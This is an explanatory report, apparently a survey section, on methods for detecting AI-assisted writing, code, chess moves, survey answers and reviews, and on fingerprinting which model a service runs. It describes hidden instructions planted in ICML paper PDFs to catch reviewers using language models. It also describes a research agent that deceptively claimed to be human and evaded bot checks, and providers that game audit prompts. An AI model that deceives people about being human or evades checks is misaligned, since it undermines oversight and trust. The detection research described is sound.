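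Excess-vocabulary methods avoid Q altogether. They work like estimates of excess deaths in a pandemic, by comparing what happened with what earlier years predict. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), from the same group as Holzwarth and colleagues, introduced the approach, and the group has since identified 379 marker words, such as "delves" and "potential", whose use rose sharply after ChatGPT. If q is the share of papers that contain a marker word now, h the share expected from the trend in 2018–2022, and a the unknown share among AI-assisted papers, then

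AI share = (q − h)/(a − h) ≥ (q − h)/(1 − h).

The inequality holds because a, the share of AI-involved abstracts that contain the word, can't exceed 1. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with the 33% expected from the trend. At least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 25%, of the abstracts therefore involved AI.

Counting papers that contain any word from a larger set tightens the bound, because nearly every AI-assisted paper then contains at least one. If the set is too large, nearly every human-written paper does too, and the estimate becomes unstable. Holzwarth and colleagues tried sets of different sizes, discarded those that gave unstable estimates, and kept the highest bound. On simulated data with a known share of AI use, the result was always within two percentage points of that share.

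Applied to 1.2 million papers, the method estimated that 89% of those from December 2025 had AI writing or editing somewhere in the text, including light polishing. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods sections.

The result depends heavily on the expected rate h. Suppose 98% of papers contain a marker word and the trend predicts 82%. The estimated share of AI-assisted papers is then 89%. If scientists have picked up these words from reading AI text, so that 90% of unaided papers would now contain one, the true share is 80%. Some writers also avoid notorious words such as "delves", which lowers the estimate. Surveys support a high figure. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, over 70% of researchers said they used AI for help with writing.

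### Code and the traces of coding tools

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. The human examples came mostly from 2018. One language model described each human function in English, and another wrote new code from the description to produce the AI examples. The classifier had an AUC of 0.964, and it attributed to AI 30.1% of the functions that US programmers contributed to public projects in December 2024.

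Coding tools also sign some of their work, for example by naming themselves in the record of a change. Searching for these signatures rarely causes false alarms but misses a lot of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of proposed code changes at AI research projects by mid-2026, which it presents as a minimum. The results also depend on which records are checked. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared commits, which are saved changes, with pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent by pull requests but nearly absent from commits, and the reverse was true of Anthropic's Claude Code. Counting only pull requests missed 79% of the Claude Code users found through commits.

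### Chess moves and engines

Chess has the most developed methods for detecting a machine's help from decisions alone. Chess programs, called engines, play far better than any person, so a player who secretly consults one will choose the moves it ranks highest unusually often. Strong players also find many of those moves unaided, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compares each player's moves with what their rating predicts.

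Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained*, gives the expected figures. Over 100 moves, a player rated 1400 should match the engine's first choice about 39 times, a player rated 2100 about 50 times, and an elite player rated 2800 about 61 times. A quick screening test uses these averages to find unusual results. Only a slower "full test" supports a judgment:

1. The model uses the player's rating to estimate how well they distinguish good moves from slightly worse ones and how reliably they avoid blunders.
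2. It gives every legal move in every position a probability.
3. It adds up the probabilities p of the engine's favourite moves to get the expected number of matches, E, and compares this with the actual number, M:

z = (M − E) / √(Σ p(1 − p)).

4. It reduces z by 10–15%, because moves in the same game aren't independent.

If p is 0.5 in each of 100 positions, then E is 50 and the denominator is 5. A player who matches the engine in 70 of those positions has a z-score of 4, or about 3.5 after the reduction. The full test often clears players whom the screening flagged, usually because they had faced positions with one obvious move, where anyone would match the engine.

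A high z-score is weaker evidence when officials test many players. Regan estimates that official prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year.

| z-score | Chance that an honest player scores this high | Honest players expected to do so among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2,275 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 135 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 |

*Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in person. At the lower rate, 100,000 results include ten cheats. Even if all ten reached a z-score of 4, about three honest players would too, so the odds of guilt would be only about three to one. Regan wants a z-score of at least 5 before officials rely on statistics alone. Online, where perhaps one player in 100 cheats, a z-score of 4 gives odds of about 300 to one.

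Other evidence reduces the move-quality score needed to detect cheating. Online platforms record clicks, the timing of moves and switches to another window. If move quality and this behaviour each give a z-score of 3.5, and honest players' scores on the two are independent, the combined z-score is (3.5 + 3.5)/√2, or 4.95.

A normal score doesn't rule out cheating, because a player who consults an engine for one decisive move per game would barely change the average. When Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, accused Hans Niemann of cheating in 2022, Regan found Niemann's recent play within the expected range for his rating but did not exonerate him, Time reported.

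Few other decisions suit this method as well as chess moves do. To test whether a loan officer was following an AI system, an investigator would need a copy of that system, hundreds of the officer's decisions, and a record of what comparable officers decide without it. Agreement on easy cases would not be evidence of AI use, just as playing a forced move in chess is not evidence of using an engine.

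### Reviews that last 1.2 seconds

The speed of decisions can show that nobody considered a case, even when the investigator has no copy of the system. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records from Cigna, a large US health insurer. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor described approving denials in batches of 50.

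The figures are strong evidence that the doctors were not making the decisions, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but they don't show that AI was making them. According to ProPublica, Cigna's software compared each claim with a list of tests that the company accepted for each diagnosis. A lookup table is enough for that, and a team at Cigna had created the system more than a decade earlier. Cigna called it "incorrect" that its doctors reject cases without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment.

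A language model could produce the same timings, so identifying the technology requires internal documents or testimony. Slow decisions don't rule out AI use, because a doctor could spend ten minutes on a case and then copy an AI system's recommendation.

### Hidden instructions in peer review

An investigator who controls the material that people work on can plant a trap in it. ICML, a third large AI conference, assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to a policy that banned language models altogether. All of them had agreed to accept it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organizers caught violators:

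1. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that a language model would read but a person wouldn't see. It told the model to include both phrases in the review.
3. They searched the reviews for each paper's pair of phrases, and a person checked every match.

The organizers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people and rejected 497 papers submitted by some of those reviewers. Because they chose the phrases at random, they could calculate the null distribution, as a watermark's designer can. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review, among all those under the ban, at 0.0001, which is far stronger than a false-positive rate of 0.01% per review.

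The trap catches only careless users. Most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time in advance tests, but a reviewer could remove it, reword the output or paste in only part of the paper. News of the method also spread during the review period. The 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, are therefore a minimum. A match doesn't show how much of the judgment was the reviewer's own, though that didn't matter under a complete ban. Atito, a researcher who found a similar prompt in her own NeurIPS paper, told The Transmitter that the method is a "poor mechanism" that doesn't address the bigger problems of peer review.

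### Survey respondents and web agents

Researchers running paid online surveys have long used trick questions to catch inattentive respondents and simple bots. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. It kept to an invented identity, remembered its earlier answers, and simulated reading time, mouse movements and typing errors. When told to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

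That shows what an agent can do, but it doesn't measure how many agents are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that Westwood mixes up people who use a chatbot for some answers, agents sent to a single survey, and agents that maintain an account on a survey platform for months. Westwood tested only the second. One of the critics works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it.

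The distinction helps explain some conflicting estimates. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs in surveys of 250 people in mid-2025. They estimated that under 10% of respondents on Prolific used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used one, and they found no agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that used the company's own tool to look for chatbots completing surveys. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk.

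Prolific's tool had flagged none of the 124 surveys completed by humans. But with a sample that small, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 2.4%, so the flags from the 12 companies could all be false positives. The tool also caught all 125 surveys completed by known agents. It is less clear whether it would catch an agent designed to hide, like Westwood's, and Westwood points out that outsiders can't test the tool.

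Some agents can still be detected by their behaviour. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors did little better than chance against agents imitating whole respondents. Combining several behavioural cues raised the average AUC by 0.14 over the best existing detector, although targeted prompts could defeat any single cue.

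Companies that run AI agents can make them identifiable to websites. Under a standard called HTTP Message Signatures, the company signs each of its agent's requests with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a published key. A valid signature is strong evidence that the request came from the company's agent, even if the agent's mouse movements look human. A missing signature means little, because ordinary visitors don't sign their requests and a fraudster's agent wouldn't either. Survey researchers can use signatures to exclude agents that identify themselves, but behavioural checks remain the main defence against the others.

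### The Minab strike and the missing logs

On 28 February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. US forces were choosing targets with Maven, a Palantir system that uses Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them and match them with weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He still believed that the military had respected the principle that "a human makes the final decision", but The Next Web pointed out that he couldn't know this without knowing how the model was used.

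None of the methods above would settle the matter, because there is no text to test and no record of which targets officers would have chosen without Maven. The US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel, so we can't tell from that rate how long anyone spent on the school.

Investigators could answer most of the question with three sets of logs. Claude's inputs and outputs, with times and model versions, would show whether it processed anything about the site. Maven's records would show whether that output reached the target list, which intelligence supported it and when that intelligence dated from. A log of the officers' actions would show who opened the file, for how long, what they changed and who approved the strike. Investigators would also need assurance that nobody had altered the logs. Even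 complete logs wouldn't prove that officers would have spared the school without Claude's advice.

Some laws require records like these for civilian decisions. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, to log events automatically. Organizations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when such a system helps decide their case. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The EU's data protection law, in force since May 2018, already gives people a right to information when software makes important decisions about them without real human involvement.

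Neither law covers a US military strike. Whether the public learns what Claude did at Minab depends on the Pentagon releasing its records, or on Congress or a court forcing it to.

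## Identifying which model is behind an output or a service

Someone with a system's full logs can look up which model produced an output. People without the logs have to infer it. A publisher may want to know which model wrote a text, a customer who pays for GPT-5 may want to check that the service runs GPT-5, and a developer may suspect that a rival built its model from the developer's own.

### Which model wrote a text

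Models differ in wording and layout, and a classifier can learn these differences. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites a classifier that picked the right chat system out of five for 97.1% of texts, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy was 88.9% when the words in the texts were shuffled, and 73.1% when the classifier used only formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Much of the signal is therefore in features an editor can easily change.

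Accuracy drops when there are more candidates or the texts differ more from the classifier's training data. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a classifier given a single output identified the model's family 80.4% of the time but the exact model only 49.6% of the time. The method in *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) learns how each family writes and attributes a text to the family under which it is most probable. It was right 74% of the time when both the subject area and the model version were new to it.

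These classifiers choose from a fixed list, so one trained to recognize five models will name one of the five even if a sixth wrote the text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked five leading models, without giving them a list, to name the source of texts by 34 models from 11 developers. The three strongest attributed almost every text by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to Claude. So when one of them names Claude, the text could still be by Kimi K3. A watermark gives a more direct answer, but only the holder of the key can check it.

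### Fingerprinting by chosen questions

An investigator who can query a model can choose questions that bring out its differences from other models. *LLMmap* (2024) introduced this approach, known as fingerprinting. As *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes the procedure, it has four steps:

1. Send the unknown model eight fixed questions.
2. Convert each question and its answer into lists of numbers that represent their content.
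3. Feed all eight pairs into a trained network, which condenses them into one fingerprint of 384 numbers.
4. Find the known model with the closest fingerprint.

LLMmap identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, according to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*.

Even one-word answers can be enough to identify a model. For example, models asked to pick a random number tend to give some numbers more often than others, and which numbers these are varies by model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) fingerprinted 165 models from single-token answers to ten tasks in four languages, for under $35 in total. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally common, each error rate was 7.3%. With only about 120 queries per check, it was 10.6%.

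### Comparing a service with the real model

Many companies sell access to models that they did not make, and they can save money by running a cheaper version. One common method is quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the customer's question into a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the service's answers come from the same distribution as those of a trusted copy, such as the weights that Meta publishes for its Llama models. The test works as follows:

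1. Send the same prompts to the service and the trusted copy, and collect several completions of each prompt from both.
2. Measure the similarity k of any two completions of the same prompt. Gao and colleagues used the share of positions at which they have the same token or, for commercial services, the same character.
3. Compute the distance between the two collections:

distance = average k within the service + average k within the reference − 2 × average k between them.

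4. Pool the completions, relabel them at random as "service" or "reference", and recompute the distance. Repeat this many times.
5. Flag the service if its real distance is larger than nearly all the relabelled ones.

Suppose two completions from the service match at 28% of positions on average, two from the reference match at 24%, and a pair with one from each matches at 18%. The distance is 0.28 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.16. If only 1% of the random relabellings give a distance at least that large, the p-value is 0.01. The relabelled distances form the null distribution because the labels would be arbitrary if both collections came from the same source.

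In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider, and flagged 11. At their 1% significance level, they would expect about 0.3 flags by chance. Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but so did those of Microsoft's Azure and Deepinfra.

A flag doesn't show why the outputs differ. Outputs from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's completions were also less varied than the reference's, so a different sampling setting could explain at least part of the difference.

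### How a dishonest provider can pass

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several ways to cheat these tests. Quantization alone was enough to defeat text classifiers, which distinguished a model's output from that of its quantized version with only about 50% accuracy, the same as chance. Quantization also had little effect on benchmark scores. A quantized 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, against 78.2% for the original.

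A provider can also mix models. When a provider served a quantized model for a fifth of requests, the test from Gao and colleagues flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. A provider can instead recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, which defeats any test that relies on a fixed set of prompts, including LLMmap.

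### Resellers

Some resellers offer OpenAI's or Google's models in countries that those companies don't serve. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They ran LLMmap on eight models from each of three resellers. The table shows which model each endpoint most resembled.

| Advertised model | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
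|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | as advertised | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as advertised |
| GPT-5 mini | as advertised | as advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | as advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | as advertised | as advertised | as advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | as advertised | as advertised | as advertised |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek V3-0324 | as advertised | Gemma-2-9B |
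| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat | as advertised | DeepSeek Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) failed. On six endpoints whose true models were known, the method wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time, so errors at those rates can't explain most of the failures. The failures differ in seriousness. Selling GLM-4-9B, a small open model, as GPT-5 would be an obvious fraud. Four other endpoints resembled a larger or newer model from the same company, which a reseller trying to save money has little reason to supply, so some of those may be fingerprinting errors.

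Passing the fingerprint test did not guarantee quality. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint, yet they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A customer who cares about medical answers should also test those directly.

A newer test is cheap enough to repeat often. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service five questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as letters, numbers or colours, 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the frequencies of the answers with those from the official service and gives a p-value. They combine the five p-values as

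T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − p)], and overall p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

This lets one revealing question count even if the others show nothing. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the overall p-value is about 0.005.

Across 16 current models, the test clearly separated honest services from those that had swapped in another model. For the four models with published costs, an audit cost at most five cents and was correct more than 99.5% of the time. The method can also estimate how much traffic a service diverts by finding the mixture of two models' answers that best fits the observed ones. In simulations with an even split, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and under two with 500. The method addresses random mixing, but a service that recognizes the five questions can still cheat.

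A service that runs the advertised model can also fail the test. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings or added a system prompt, a standing instruction that the customer doesn't see. With some neutral prompts and small changes in settings, the test often flagged the model. With larger changes, such as a persona or a long added context, GPT-6 Sol failed every time. A positive result therefore means that the service doesn't behave like the official one under the requested settings. Concluding that the provider substituted another model requires further evidence, such as a close match to a particular cheaper model.

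### Silent changes

A provider can also change a model after customers have tested it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over 24-hour windows and looked for unusually large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the four providers they contacted confirmed a change, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

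Most services don't reveal token probabilities, but Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect changes to a model from its output alone, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They set the temperature, which controls how varied the output is, to zero, so that the model should always give its most probable token. Then they looked for prompts that still produced different answers on different tries because two tokens were almost exactly tied. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and one answer then dominates.

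Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. The other seven lack direct confirmation. Both methods also react to new hardware or software, so an alarm is a reason to run a fuller test, not proof that the provider changed the model.

### What token probabilities reveal

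Token probabilities can also expose part of a model's design. A language model's last step multiplies an internal list of m numbers, h, by a fixed matrix W to get a raw score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h.

A language model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but it computes their scores from only m numbers, where m is the model's width. If m were 2, every possible list of 100,000 scores would lie on a single plane. Someone who collects more than m lists can therefore find m by counting how many are linearly independent. The width is a clue to the model's size, which also depends on the number of layers and other design choices.

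Services showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but some let customers raise or lower any token's score. Researchers could reconstruct the full list of probabilities by raising other tokens' scores until they appeared among the top few. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this kind of access in 2024 to recover the hidden width of commercial models. Several major providers then removed or restricted the feature, according to Cai and colleagues. In March 2025 OpenAI still returned up to 20 token probabilities, while Anthropic returned none. Chauvin and colleagues later got probabilities from only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

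The restrictions protect trade secrets, but they also remove the best software evidence that a service runs the right model. An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can compare probabilities directly and often detect even quantization.

### Whether one model derives from another

A developer can build on another developer's model by copying its weights and training them further (fine-tuning) or by training a separate model on its outputs (distillation).

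A fine-tuned model's weights usually contain strong evidence of which model it came from. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even on the same data, whereas a lightly fine-tuned copy keeps most of the original's. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models' internal states rather than their weights. It runs each model on fixed prompts, reads its internal state at four depths, and converts each state into a list of the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Similar lists suggest a shared origin. Tests like this require access to the weights, so outsiders can use them only on open models.

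Output tests work on closed models but are weaker evidence that one model was derived from another. When *Beyond QA Matching* used LLMmap to find the parents of 22 derived models, LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only five and in the top three for 11. Distillation is even harder to establish because the student doesn't contain the teacher's weights, so only its behaviour can show the connection.

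Shared training data can produce the same resemblance. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models and found that those from the same family usually wrote more alike than those of the same size, which they attribute to training data. Two companies that train on the same web pages, or buy examples from the same supplier, may end up with similar models. The web now contains a lot of AI-generated text, and researchers have published large collections of chats with commercial models. A model trained on these could pick up GPT-4's habits even if its developer never sent OpenAI a request.

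The name a model gives itself is weak evidence of which model it is, even when the name is correct, because the provider can supply it in a hidden instruction. Cai and colleagues used such instructions to tell Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's Llama, and the models often gave that identity when asked. A Chinese model that calls itself Claude may instead have learned the phrase from Claude's answers, but those could have come from public web pages.

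### The distillation dispute

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests, often sent through resellers that hid who was asking. The agencies call distillation a legitimate research technique in general but object to using it to copy restricted capabilities in breach of the American companies' terms.

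Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. That defense does not settle whether these companies used it as alleged. According to Reuters, a US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

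The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used, but gives no account records or output comparisons to support the lists. One list includes GPT-5 as a source for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 not until August of that year. The agencies may mean later updates of the DeepSeek models, but they don't specify.

American developers hold the best evidence about who collected the data, because they can see the requests, payments and network addresses behind each account. The NSA, CISA and the FBI suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. These patterns can reveal bulk collection, but heavy traffic alone doesn't identify a Chinese developer, because a reseller's account may combine requests from thousands of ordinary customers. Payment records, or internal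 project names in the prompts, would be stronger evidence. Even then, developers could tell from the logs only that a company had collected the answers, not that it had trained a particular model on them.

The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Detectors often mistake K3's writing for Claude's, which is consistent with the allegation but doesn't show how Moonshot got the data. To judge how surprising the resemblance is, an investigator would need comparable models whose developers had certainly not distilled Claude. Such models are hard to find now that Claude's writing is all over the web.

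The strongest case would connect the two kinds of evidence. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspicious accounts so that the data is less useful. If a company recorded its alterations and the same ones later appeared in a rival's model, that would link the requests to the training. Some watermarks can also carry over to a model trained on marked text.

### Hardware attestation

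For the question of which model a service runs, special hardware can replace inference from outputs with a signed statement. Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that the provider's other software can't read or alter. A check could work like this:

1. The provider loads the model into the isolated area.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the software and weights there, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls.
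3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one that the model's developer has published.

Quantizing or fine-tuning the model would change the hash. Recent Nvidia chips support this method, and the slowdown seems modest. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by under 3% and the wait for the first token rose by 16%.

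The provider has to agree to use attestation, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Each answer also needs a verifiable link to the protected area, or the provider could attest one model and send requests to another. With a closed model, the hash shows only that the service runs the file the developer approved. The hash can't settle the dispute over Kimi K3, because it identifies the model's weights but doesn't reveal what Moonshot trained them on.

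## Testing whether a given text was in the training data

A novelist who suspects that a company trained its model on her book usually can't see the training data, but she can give the model a passage and measure how well it predicts the words. Models predict text slightly better if they were trained on it, and a membership inference test checks for that difference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced such tests to study privacy, which is why researchers call them "attacks". One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where merely learning that someone's record was in the training data could reveal something private.

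### Familiar text and easy text

Training makes the training text more probable under the model, which lowers the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on that text. The simplest test flags a text if its loss is below a threshold, but conventional prose also has a low loss, even if it was not in the training data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, found that training on a document once lowers its loss by an average of 0.022 per token, which would reduce a perplexity of 20 to about 19.6. The losses of a recipe and a poem can easily differ by more than that when neither was in the training data. When Banaei and colleagues compared documents of the same type, length and difficulty, the loss test had an AUC of 0.519, barely better than guessing.

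A low loss by itself is therefore weak evidence that a passage was in the training data. The tester also needs to know what the loss would have been if the developer had left the passage out.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA, short for "likelihood-ratio attack", estimates this by training other models. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published it in 2022. To test one text, the tester does the following:

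1. Train many reference models in the same way as the target model, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. About half of these models will have trained on the text in question.
2. Compute the text's loss under every reference model.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on the text ("in") and another to the losses from models that didn't ("out").
4. Compute the text's loss under the target model and see which curve fits it better:

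Λ = p(loss | in) / p(loss | out).

Suppose the "out" models have an average loss of 3.00 on a passage and the "in" models 2.95, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target model's loss is 2.94, the height of the "in" curve at that loss is proportional to exp(−0.02) and the height of the "out" curve to exp(−0.72). Their ratio, Λ, is exp(0.70), or about 2, which roughly doubles the odds that the developer trained on the passage.

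If training on the passage lowered its loss further, so that the "in" models averaged 2.80, a loss of 2.82 under the target model would give a Λ of about 600. A stock legal notice might have a loss of 1.00 under both groups of models. Λ would then be 1, and the low loss would be no evidence that the notice was in the training data.

*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) cites a 2019 proof that the logarithm of this ratio is the best possible score, but estimating the two curves still takes a lot of computation. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that LiRA needs tens or hundreds of reference models. Few outsiders could afford to train even one model the size of GPT-5.

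### Scores that need no reference models

Tests that need less compute try to correct for how hard a text is to predict using only the target model. *EL-MIA* (2025) describes several. The zlib score compares the model's loss on the text with how far a file-compression program can shrink it, since repetitive text is easy to predict and to compress. Another method compares the model's loss on the text with its loss on slightly altered versions, much as DetectGPT does to detect AI writing.

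Min-K% looks only at the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. The tester picks a percentage k, often 20, finds the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and averages their logarithms:

Min-K% score = (1/|E|) Σ log p(i), summed over the set E of least probable tokens.

In a 100-token passage with k = 20, the score depends on 20 tokens. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives low probability, such as an odd name or an unexpected turn, and that training on the text raises those probabilities somewhat. A higher score therefore suggests that the text was in the training data. A variant called Min-K%++ also adjusts each token's score for how spread out the model's predictions were at that point.

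ReCaLL measures how much a text's log-probability changes when it is preceded by passages that the developer certainly didn't train on. It assumes that these passages disrupt the model's predictions more if the model was trained on the text.

All of these tests need token probabilities, which most commercial services no longer show. They also only approximate a comparison with how the model would behave if it had not trained on the text. A rare surname can have a high probability because the model trained on this passage or on other pages about the same person.

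### Why pretraining leaves a faint trace

Most disputes concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses an enormous collection of general text. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) trained OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on 4 trillion tokens in this stage. A novel of 130,000 tokens would make up about one part in 30 million of that. Developers typically train on each text only once or a few times, so one text has little effect on the weights.

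Later training weakens that effect. Banaei and colleagues tracked documents through the final part of OLMo's training and found that 39% of a document's measured peak effect remained after 4,000 to 6,000 more weight updates, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

It can also be unclear what counts as being in the training data. A developer might leave out a news article but include three websites that quote most of it. Kim, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, point out that such overlaps remain even after careful removal of duplicates, and that paraphrases make the boundary even less clear. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, had this problem when they looked for research papers from arXiv that OLMo's pretraining had not included. They rejected any candidate if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared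 in the training data, which ruled out every arXiv candidate.

Tests can mistake this kind of overlap for membership. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flagged items that merely resembled a training item. Training on some documents can also raise the probability a model assigns to distinct documents from the same field. After Banaei and colleagues added thousands of arXiv papers to OLMo's training, the log-probability of arXiv papers they had not added rose by 0.042 per token. The extra gain from training on a paper itself was only 0.023.

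### LiRA at scale

The tests that need little compute might do badly on pretraining data because they are crude, or because there is little to find. To separate the two explanations, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on a larger scale than anyone had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on web text. Each attack used 128 reference models trained on random halves of the same pool, so members and non-members differed only by chance. The largest pool held 100 million texts.

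When each model made a single pass over the amount of text recommended for its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters, 0.547 for one with 489 million and 0.553 for the largest. More reference models wouldn't have helped much, since doubling their number to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeating the training data had a larger effect. With a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

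LiRA's results for individual texts were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues repeated the training with the texts in different orders and checked how often LiRA identified each true member. It identified many of them about half the time, so the result for a given text could depend on how the developer shuffled the data. Half the texts in the pool were members, but even among the 1,000 that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 287 were not.

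These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. OLMo 2 1B trained on thousands per parameter, so LiRA might do even worse on a model like that.

### One document, with and without

Banaei and colleagues got close to the ideal comparison on a real model. AI2 publishes OLMo's training data and the exact order in which the model trained on it. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training but replaced a small part of the data with new documents. To choose these, they matched documents of similar difficulty into 7,814 pairs and picked one from each pair at random. They used AI2's own model, which was trained on the same data apart from the replacements, as the reference.

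Training had a clear effect on average. In 85% of the main set of pairs, the included document gained more probability than its partner. But although the test had an AUC of 0.767, it identified only 3.8% of the included documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a flag multiplies the odds that a document was in the training data by 3.8, and a negative result hardly changes them. If 5% of the documents under suspicion were in the training data, only 17% of the flags would be right.

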